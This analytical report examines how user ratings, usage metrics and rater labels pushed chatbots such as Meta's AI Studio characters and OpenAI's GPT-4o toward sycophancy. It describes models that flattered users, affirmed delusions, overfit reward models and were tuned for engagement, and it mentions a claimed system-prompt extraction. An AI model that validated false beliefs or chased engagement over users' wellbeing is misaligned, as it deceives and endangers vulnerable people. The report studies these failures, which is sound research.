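In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that heavy users are worse off. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to find signs of emotional content in over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most people rarely had emotional conversations, but a few had them very often. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, the majority almost never showed most of these signs, while a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.

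The team also ran a 28-day trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants who used it longest became more emotionally dependent on it, showed more signs of compulsive use and socialised less with other people. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

That correlation can't show that heavy use caused the decline. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or to one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Those who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), still found that longer use predicted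 less socialising after adjusting for how much people socialised at the start. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, and that adjustment wouldn't account for the breakup.

On average, participants ended the month less lonely and socialising less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

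The random assignment gives stronger evidence about the chatbot's manner, but the results are mixed. The researchers instructed one voice to be more engaging and the other to be more professional. The engaging voice expressed more emotion, but it wasn't clear that users did so in return. Voice users had better outcomes than text users on several measures after the researchers adjusted for time spent. However, the version people received may have affected how long they used it, and adjusting for that weakens the advantage of random assignment. The trial didn't measure sycophancy or false beliefs, so it can't show whether agreement leads to heavy use.

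A small group of intense users can affect message volume much more than retention. Suppose 990 people send 10 messages a week and 10 people send 500. If a new version makes those 10 people double their use, the average number of messages rises by a third, but the share of people who return doesn't change. A company that uses message volume to decide which versions to launch would count this as a great success, even if all 10 were staying up every night to work on theories that a friend would have talked them out of.

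### Telling a useful product from a compulsive one

Many people return to a chatbot because it helps them with problems such as fixing code or understanding a letter from the tax office. Chai's results partly support this, since showing fewer replies that users rejected did more for retention than prolonging conversations did. Treating every rise in usage as a warning sign would penalise companies whose usage rose because they improved their product.

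Kleinberg and colleagues suggest data that could distinguish between the two explanations. A company can ask people after a session whether the time was well spent and compare their answers with session length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls in long sessions, the product is probably valuable but hard to stop using. The company can also ask how much time people wanted to spend and subtract that from the time they actually spent.

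Behaviour can also help show whether people value their sessions or are continuing on impulse. If visits get longer while fewer people choose to visit, some users have probably decided that the product isn't worth the risk of being drawn in. Prompts to take a break provide another test, because someone who is getting something out of the session will usually carry on, whereas someone continuing on impulse may stop. It would also be a bad sign if more people switched such prompts on as the company optimised for usage.

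None of this would identify the encryption theorist. He would report no wasted time, dismiss the break prompt and turn up every evening, like a student who is learning real cryptography. To tell them apart, the company would need information that doesn't depend on his opinion of the conversation, such as whether the formula had solved a published test problem. It could also take claims that experts had already judged false and randomly vary how firmly the chatbot corrects users who make them. A few months later, it could ask those users what they now believe and whether they still use the product.

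## Meta's character chatbots: all three channels in one system

Meta used labels from paid raters, user ratings and usage metrics together to develop the chatbots in AI Studio, where people create characters and talk to them. At the July 2024 launch, Meta (2024) suggested characters that teach cooking or write captions, and its examples included a dog that gives positive affirmations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al.) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, built between January 2024 and April 2025. In August 2026, Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters and said it was moving existing ones to newer models, so the paper covers an older system than the current one.

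### One round of development

Meta wanted people to use the characters more, but a week's usage figures don't show which replies to reinforce. Nie and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict which replies people would find engaging, trained the chatbot on those predictions, and ran an A/B test to see whether usage rose.

Each round drew on conversations with internal testers and, after the launch, with real users. Trained annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. The team used these rankings to train two kinds of preference model. One scores a single reply, and the other predicts which of two replies annotators would pick.

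Training started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The team chose fine-tuning examples by rejection sampling, keeping the best reply to a prompt only if its score passed a threshold. Some candidates came from a 405-billion-parameter version that Meta didn't deploy, for efficiency reasons. After fine-tuning on these and other examples, the team trained the chatbot directly on a small set of comparisons to fix urgent safety and style problems. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the preference models supplied the main reward.

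Before a release, annotators talked to the current and new versions side by side. After each turn, the software picked one of the two replies at random to continue the conversation, so that neither version benefited from its own earlier replies. In the A/B test, 10% of users typically got the new version for seven days while another 10% kept the current one. The team compared the two groups on engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all).

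The A/B tests also helped the team choose training methods. Switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%, and using prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%. Usage could therefore shape the chatbot through the choice of training method, even though a preference model provided the reward for each reply.

### Paid annotators who rewarded engagement

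Meta's labels came from paid annotators but rewarded engagement, which shows why the source of a signal doesn't settle what it rewards.

Meta may have used contractors for a similar purpose elsewhere. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) describes a project with the data-labelling company Alignerr that aimed to bring users back and improve retention. The article relies on documents seen by Business Insider.

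Annotators for the character chatbots also marked replies that broke a character's instructions, and sometimes rewrote those replies. The violation rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. That drop is usually an improvement, but some instructions call for agreeing with the user. If the man with the encryption formula creates a fellow codebreaker who believes in his work, a reply that corrects him could count as a violation.

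People also disagree about what is engaging, so a single label is very noisy. In one experiment, three annotators independently judged each pair of replies. A preference model trained on these labels correctly predicted about 71% of the unanimous judgements, but only about 60% of labels drawn at random from the three annotators. A model without this training scored 67% and 59%.

The preference models also predicted annotators' labels better when the annotators rated existing conversations (about 75% accuracy) than when they rated conversations they had held themselves (about 65%). Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing nature of live conversation. Another possibility is that people judge replies to their own messages by more personal standards.

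Meta therefore had labels from people who wrote the prompts and from people who didn't, collected under guidelines that changed little over time. It could have used them to investigate Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement more when judging replies to their own prompts, but the published comparison covers only how predictable the labels were.

### Eight versions after the launch

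The table shows how often a preference model ranked the new version's reply above the old one's, and how usage changed in the A/B test. "Internal" and "user" refer to the conversations used to train each preference model.

| Version | Released | Win rate, internal | Win rate, user | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
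| 9 | September 2024 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | November 2024 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | January 2025 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | February 2025 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | March 2025 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements, which is slightly generous because neither of version 8's changes was larger than the margin of error. If every change lasted and the effects compounded, breadth would have grown by about 21% and depth by about 74%. The long-term effect could be smaller, because a seven-day test may partly measure interest in something new.

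Some of the growth also came from images more than from what the characters said. Version 9 let users ask for images, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. Version 10 added images that the chatbot sent without being asked, and Nie and colleagues consider these the main reason for that version's gain.

The preference models tended to overstate progress even before the launch. They scored each new version higher than its predecessor in 54–58% of comparisons, while human annotators preferred the new version in only 50–53%. For version 4, the figures were 57.4% and 50.2%. This is unsurprising, because training had selected replies that such a model scored highly, including some that it scored too highly.

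### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on the user-traffic model, 70.7%, but only 43.7% on the internal one. Breadth barely changed, and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The harm may therefore have been very small, but the result was clearly disappointing after version 11's gain of 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the reward model. A preference model is most reliable on replies similar to those in its training data. Strong optimisation pushes the chatbot towards replies unlike that data, where the model's scores are less accurate, and favours the ones it scores too highly. A second model trained on other conversations will often make different errors, so a large disagreement between the two is a useful sign of overfitting.

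They also describe a burst of emoji use around versions 11 and 12. Their figures don't clearly support this, since 20.2% of replies contained emojis in version 10, 15.9% in version 11 and 16.7% in version 12.

Annotators supplied the preference judgements, and "user traffic" describes where the conversations came from, so the failure did not test thumbs-up data. Nie and colleagues still cite version 12 as a reason for caution with models that predict a thumbs-up or a further message. Those models' scores had trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so the scores don't seem to have signalled the failure either.

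After version 12, the team decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The cap limits how far training can optimize the reward, much like a smaller β in the formula above.

The evidence for that exact number is weak. Versions 11 and 14 had user-traffic win rates of 66.5% and 68.1%, and both did well in their A/B tests. Version 14 did meet the limit on the model that compares two replies directly, with 64.0%. The gap between the internal and user-traffic models separates version 12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with at most 11 for any other version. But with only one failure, several rules would fit.

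Neither rule would detect a harmful trait that annotators and users both liked. If both liked replies that called a user's theory brilliant, the two preference models would both score those replies highly, usage might rise, and the version would look like a success.

### Four biases in user signals

In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that models predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up ranked chatbot versions much as the preference models did. But they judged these user-signal models unsuitable as a direct reward because of four biases, whose size they don't report.

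Users often gave their thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question that came before it. As a result, the thumbs-up model scored wordy answers higher than questions. That could be a problem when a user presents a doubtful theory. A good reply to the encryption theorist might start by asking how large his test numbers were, but this model would tend to give a higher score to a long answer that skipped the question.

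Thumbs-up reactions, like the hearts that Han and colleagues studied, tended to come at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and good-nights.

Nie and colleagues write that this ending bias reproduces the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The comparison is loose, because a friendly goodbye doesn't endorse anything, whereas OpenAI described a model that validated doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The bias shows that a thumbs-up model can reward pleasantness, but such a model may or may not also reward agreement with false claims.

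The ratio of positive to negative signals also varied with the type of chat, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict reactions fairly well from the type of chat, regardless of the reply. It could also use the user's mood in earlier turns, and Nie and colleagues found that their models gave this too much weight.

Like users' moods in the heart data, these last two biases matter less when the system compares replies to the same message. But a reply can change the type of chat, for example by turning a question about cryptography into a story in which the user is a hunted genius. If role-play tends to earn more positive signals, the model might score that reply higher just because it switched to role-play.

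Comparing scores across conversations also causes problems, even with annotators' labels. When the team looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average preference scores, it got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because longer conversations scored lower. It then switched to choosing prompts whose candidate replies varied most in score.

### Ranking candidates instead of rewarding them

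Han and colleagues trained directly on predicted hearts and found that their heart model penalised justified refusals. Removing some of the data responsible hardly helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. Nie and colleagues used user signals only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for the next round of fine-tuning.

When the system picks one of N candidates, one round of ranking can make a reply at most N times as likely as it was before. If 1 in 1,000 replies to the encryption theorist endorses his formula, a system with eight candidates will select an endorsement at most 8 times in 1,000. Reinforcement learning with a strong reward has no such fixed limit.

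The limit is much looser over several rounds, because each version is trained on the chosen replies and then generates new candidates. In the extreme case where endorsements always rank first and fine-tuning copies the selected replies perfectly, three rounds would raise the rate from 0.1% to about 40%. Meta's user signals were only one part of the ranking, so any real increase would probably be much slower.

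A habit may also become more common without being directly rewarded. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They conclude that the chatbot copies and amplifies the style of earlier turns, though the reward model could still have given higher scores to the excited wording that often accompanies emojis.

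If the chatbot copies agreement in the same way, training on conversations where it has already endorsed a user's theory could make it endorse such theories more often. Better reward labels might not prevent this, and the team would also have to screen the conversations used as prompts. Nie and colleagues already clean prompts to remove stylistic habits, but their experiment tested emojis, not agreement.

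### A warmer tone and an unmeasured effect on beliefs

The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, a relative increase of 33.2%. The share with a preachy tone fell from 26.9% in version 3 to 18.6% in version 6, a relative decrease of 30.9%. Nie and colleagues present both percentages as changes between versions 1 and 15, but their detailed figures match these shorter periods.

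Positive sentiment had reached 55.6% by version 7, the last one before the public launch. More than half of its listed rise, and all of the listed fall in preachiness, therefore happened before the public could use AI Studio, so ratings from the product's users can't explain those changes. The annotators' preferences and the team's other training choices are more plausible causes.

A less preachy chatbot may or may not be more sycophantic, and the published figures don't show which. It might still explain why the encryption formula fails, but without a lecture about humility. Or it might stop correcting him, if the AI model that judged tone treated firm corrections as lecturing.

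At one stage, the chatbot used "mind blown" in 3.2% of its replies, which would be a bad response to a man who thinks he has broken all encryption. The team later cut repetitive phrases by 60%. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size, so it may have been less able to spot the flaw in his formula.

Nie and colleagues tracked safety violations, unnecessary refusals and performance on standard knowledge tests, but they don't report how often the characters affirmed false or unusual beliefs. Researchers could roughly estimate how closely agreement and usage are linked by testing the versions on the same set of mistaken and grandiose claims and comparing the results with the A/B tests.

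## OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025: ratings, side-by-side choices and daily use combined

Meta's team judged predicted thumbs-ups too biased to use as a direct reward for its characters. OpenAI did train on thumbs data, in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people absurdly. According to employees, the company also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers and, when deciding which version to launch, considered how often people came back.

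The evidence comes from OpenAI's own posts and two newspaper investigations. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, relies on people who had worked on the model and on a memo by Altman, the chief executive.

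### How version HH won its test

Engineers made many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. They wanted a model that was better at science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The few candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety went on to an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version known internally as HH stood out. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

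Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues asked him why it mattered whether people used it at all. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the company.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off to them because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI similarly says that its fixed tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, so the only evidence against launching was the subjective impression of some expert testers. The company launched HH and later said this was "the wrong call".

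The accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion stayed out of the formal test results. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, but OpenAI's launch process didn't include one, so the objectors had no measurement to compare with the A/B results.

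The A/B test was also a poor check on HH. OpenAI had trained HH partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it counts those ratings and side-by-side preferences in its A/B tests. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers are no better. The rate at which users returned daily was a more independent measure, but flattery could have raised that too.

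OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about unearned praise. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore GG, the previous version, which dated from late March. The switch took about 24 hours.

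People liked HH in the test but hated it after the launch, possibly because they were different people. The test covered a sample of users, while the complaints came from those who cared enough to post. Another possible reason is that flattery is pleasant in a single answer but tiresome after a week. OpenAI said in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. However, HH was the default for only a few days, which was too short to show whether users would eventually have left.

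### What changed in training

OpenAI says its 2025 update to GPT-4o included several changes, among them better use of user feedback, adjustments to memory and fresher data. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A new reward can weaken an old one even if nobody changes the old one, as in the earlier example of mixed rewards. It is less obvious how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward. They may have changed the conversations that the reward model had to score. For example, a reward model trained on conversations without remembered personal details might be less reliable at scoring replies that use them.

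OpenAI doesn't say what its primary reward measured. It might have come from paid raters' labels, AI models applying the company's written rules, or both. The episode therefore doesn't establish that rater labels keep sycophancy down.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that each make a model slightly more sycophantic can make it much more so when combined. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 10% of the time, and each of three changes multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. Any one change raises the rate to 14.3%, which testers might miss, especially if they aren't measuring sycophancy. All three together raise it to 27.3%.

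OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also got mixed results when they gave chatbots an earlier conversation with the same user. The software developer Simon Willison was also suspicious of memory. He was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years (Willison, 2025).

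The April update may not have been the first time OpenAI trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first post, OpenAI describes this data as one of the signals it uses to teach its models, without limiting this to the April update. OpenAI may have used the ratings differently for earlier versions, for instance to pick examples for fine-tuning, or the April update may only have added a new reward to an existing one.

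Some of the flattery may have come from an instruction in the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted HH's system prompt, which told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". He said the prompt had changed after the rollback. The newsletter Interconnects reports that OpenAI had updated both the system prompt and the model. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix also changed the system prompt, but this doesn't show that the prompt had caused the problem, because an instruction can also suppress behavior the model learned in training.

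HH's tendency to prolong conversations is hard to explain with thumbs data alone. The chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on hearts asked fewer follow-up questions after training, though ChatGPT users may use the thumbs-up differently. Some candidates may have prolonged conversations more by chance or for other reasons, and one of them may then have done better in the A/B test because people returned to it more.

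### Training on choices between two answers

User ratings had shaped GPT-4o well before April 2025, according to the people who spoke to Schechner and colleagues. ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two answers. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results, an approach known internally as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. One person described training a user-signal model to have the same preferences as users, then using it as a reward in the training algorithm to "max out the score".

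Side-by-side choices have advantages over thumbs-up ratings. Both answers respond to the same message from the same person, so a cheerful mood or a popular topic can't explain why one was chosen. The choices also capture some opinions that thumbs data miss. For example, a user might never give a correction a thumbs-up but still prefer it to an empty compliment when he sees the two together.

In a side-by-side choice, the person who wrote the message still judges the responses. If the man with the encryption formula sees an endorsement next to a correction, he has the same reasons as before to pick the endorsement. Because the comparison is cleaner, a reward model can learn his preference more easily.

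Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals scored barely higher on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put an anonymous version on Chatbot Arena, also called LM Arena, it did far better than expected. Like ChatGPT users, Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so their votes were not much of an independent check on quality. Still, the result suggests that training on signals from ChatGPT users produced answers that also appealed to a different group of people.

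Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using them for later updates because GPT-4o was so popular. One person who worked on the model said the rise in daily users was more than statistically significant and called it a "wow" bump.

It isn't clear how much of that rise came from LUPO. The number of daily ChatGPT users also depends on new features, publicity and what competitors offer, and the article gives neither the size of the increase nor a comparison group. HH's randomised A/B test is better evidence that a change of model can bring people back more often. But the employees gave no figures for that test either, and the result reflects all the changes in HH.

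Everything published about LUPO seems to come from unnamed people. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much* (2026), a Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, also describes training on users' choices. It attributes this to people who had previously spoken to the Journal, so it probably isn't separate confirmation. OpenAI's two posts don't mention training on these choices.

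### Which signals trained the model and which selected it

| Signal | Channel | Reported use | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | In-product rating | Training reward in HH; measured in A/B tests | OpenAI |
| Choice between two answers | In-product rating | Training GPT-4o from before its release; measured in A/B tests | Unnamed people for the training, OpenAI for the A/B tests |
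| Daily return | Engagement metric | Launch decision for HH | Four employees; OpenAI says it looks at "usage patterns" |
| Total daily users | Engagement metric | Measure of the model's success | Unnamed people |
| Model Behavior's opinion | None of the three | Advice before the launch, which OpenAI overruled | OpenAI and employees |
| Primary reward | Not disclosed | Training reward that limited sycophancy | OpenAI |

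None of these accounts describes users' daily return as a training reward. It could still have made ChatGPT more sycophantic by influencing which version OpenAI launched, just as choosing the candidate with the best user retention out of eight could. The record contains little about paid raters. Schechner and colleagues contrast users' clicks with evaluations by professionals, but nobody has reported whether professional raters would have preferred HH to GG.

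Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This account is more definite than OpenAI's early assessment that each change "may have played a part". The exchanges that users liked could be those they gave a thumbs-up, those they chose in side-by-side comparisons, or both.

OpenAI changed several things at once and then chose the candidate that users liked best, so it's unclear from the outcome how much each step contributed. A proper test would start from GG, make one change at a time and measure sycophancy after each. If a version without the thumbs reward flattered people nearly as much as HH did, that reward mattered little. OpenAI made many candidates with different recipes and may already have most of the models needed for this test, but its posts don't include such a comparison.

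### The restored version was sycophantic too

When OpenAI restored GG, it told users they were getting a model with more balanced behaviour. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI didn't go back to a version before GG because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

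If the thumbs reward was new in HH, it can at most explain why HH was more sycophantic than GG, not why GG was sycophantic. GG's sycophancy might have come from LUPO, from the example responses used in fine-tuning, or from earlier launch decisions that favoured versions people returned to. It might also have come from the Model Behavior team's years of work turning ChatGPT from a "prudent robot" into a warm and empathetic friend. OpenAI's first post doesn't rule out that GG was also trained on thumbs data in some form. Even if it was, removing the reward OpenAI added in April would not have been enough, because the rollback roughly did that and GG was still sycophantic.

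The timing of users' problems also makes HH look less important. In March, Altman and other leaders began to receive emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. HH wasn't released to the public until late April. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and its article describes such conversations throughout the spring and summer, continuing long after HH was gone.

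One of those people, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, closely resembles the man with the encryption formula. ChatGPT told the recruiter that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and it advised him to warn national security agencies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say which version of ChatGPT he was using.

An A/B test could have revealed little about crises like these. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a test that gave HH to 100,000. If HH had doubled that number to 140, the average rating and the share of people who came back would hardly have changed, and some of the 70 extra people might have raised both. The cases also don't show how often GPT-4o caused a crisis, because some of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would have had one anyway.

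### GPT-5 and the demand for more user signals

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* claims significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy". Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, reports that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The page doesn't name the comparison model, presumably GPT-4o, and labels the tests preliminary.

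The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI updated the model again in October to respond better to people in distress.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback after the April update, but did not say what the change was. It also said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, rather than just whether a user liked an answer in the moment. OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. It still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. HH had done well on this measure, so a company that replaced thumbs ratings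 with daily return rates could still have launched it.

Many users disliked GPT-5 and found it cold. OpenAI had planned to remove GPT-4o, but within days Altman agreed to keep it for paying subscribers. Some users probably wanted the flattery back, but people also praised GPT-4o's warmth, and a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with everything. One man quoted in the Journal article that To Vima republished credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt and encouraging him to repair his relationship with his parents.

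The company then came under pressure to win users back. It had declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring, and in October it declared another over growth. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote in an October message that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

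In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to pause side projects and improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues report that his memo made this the top priority and called for "better use of user signals". As an example, Altman wrote that OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) uses its own sources and supports the general account of the memo, but it reported that Altman hadn't specified exactly which fixes should come first. The key phrase about user signals therefore depends on the Journal's report.

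Schechner and colleagues write that Altman thinks the company has dealt with the worst effects of user signals and can now benefit from them. This is possible in principle, because users' choices contain useful information about which answers help, and the other rewards can outweigh user ratings if those ratings have a small enough weight. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. It didn't disclose the weight or how the reward scores replies when the user is wrong.

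### GPT-4o's retirement and the lawsuits

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it did so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and newer models now had the personality improvements its fans had asked for. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was that the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

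The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o, since only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Even 0.1% came to about 100,000 people, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which describes some who tried to recreate the model on their own computers.

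Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 of the many lawsuits against OpenAI. They involved users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or had mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* covers another case, about a man who used GPT-4o for months and became convinced that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. The plaintiff alleges that when nobody took his work seriously, ChatGPT told him that "powerful forces" were watching him.

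Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

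These are allegations, and the published record supports a weaker claim. OpenAI launched a version that brought people back more often, despite doubts among its staff, and it kept training on user signals after some employees warned about them. But its written rules discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew HH within days of the launch. Neither fact fits well with a plan to make the chatbot sycophantic, although a company can end up with one unintentionally by repeatedly choosing growth when the evidence of harm is vague. The lawsuits could reveal more if they bring out internal documents, especially the weights on each reward and the A/B results for the candidates that lost to HH.

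When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said feedback from the model's fans had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It mentioned better personality, more support for creative work and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Designers can act on requests like these without using anyone's clicks as a reward, so the announcement doesn't show whether thumbs data or LUPO are still used in training. The company's statement to the Journal two months earlier suggests that some kind of user feedback is. Both statements date from the time of GPT-5.2 and don't cover the models OpenAI has released since.

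## Which channel plausibly rewards affirming an unusual belief

The history of GPT-4o can't show which channel taught it to affirm people's theories. Comparing models from different companies is more promising, because each channel should have a distinct effect on when a chatbot affirms a belief and whose beliefs it affirms.

### What each cause would look like

A channel can reward the affirming reply directly, as when the man with the encryption formula gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot that endorses it. It can also reward validation in ordinary conversations about essays, quarrels and business plans, and the chatbot may then respond to the formula the same way. Direct reward probably comes mostly from in-product ratings and engagement metrics, since paid raters almost never see conversations like his, but any of the channels could teach the general habit of validating users.

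| Possible cause | What it would have to do | Where affirmation would appear | For which users | In whose models | After which change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater labels | Favour agreement on ordinary claims, which the model extends to beliefs raters never see | From the first message, mostly on claims that are hard to check | Anyone | Nearly every company's | New rater labels |
| In-product ratings as a reward | Give higher scores to replies that please believers | Wherever the user seems to want it, so often late | People attached to the belief | Companies that train on live ratings | Adding ratings or raising their weight |
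| Launch decisions based on usage | Favour candidates that validate everyone a little more | Throughout | Anyone | Companies that compare usage in A/B tests | A series of launches, even with unchanged rewards |
| AI judges or training for warmth | Score supportive replies above corrections | From the first message | Anyone, especially people seeking support | Any company's | A new grading rubric or personality |
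| User profiles and long conversations | Give the chatbot a view to match or a story to continue | At once with a profile, otherwise late | People with a profile or a long history | Any company's | A new memory feature, without new training |

### How much data a rare group supplies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The estimate is rough. OpenAI compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also leaves out the many people with unusual beliefs who show no signs of psychosis or mania.

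As in HH's A/B test, a group this small hardly affects an average over users. If a new version makes these people 10 percentage points more likely to return the next day, the overall return rate rises by 0.007 points. If about half of all users return, an A/B test with a million people in each group has a margin of error of about 0.14 points, which is 20 times as large. A company that launches the version with the best retention therefore can't be selecting for its effect on these users, only for something that affects many more people, such as general validation.

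The group has more weight in message-level data, because people in a delusional spiral can write a great deal. OpenAI also estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The last column of the table divides that figure by the group's share of all messages.

| Messages per person, compared with other users | Group's share of all messages | Share of the group's messages that would show signs |
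|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.07% | 1 in 7 |
| 5 times as many | 0.35% | 1 in 35 |
| 20 times as many | 1.4% | 1 in 140 |
| 100 times as many | 6.5% | 1 in 650 |

If these people send 20 times the usual number of messages, a version of ChatGPT that made them write twice as much would raise its total message count by 1.4%, which a company might well notice.

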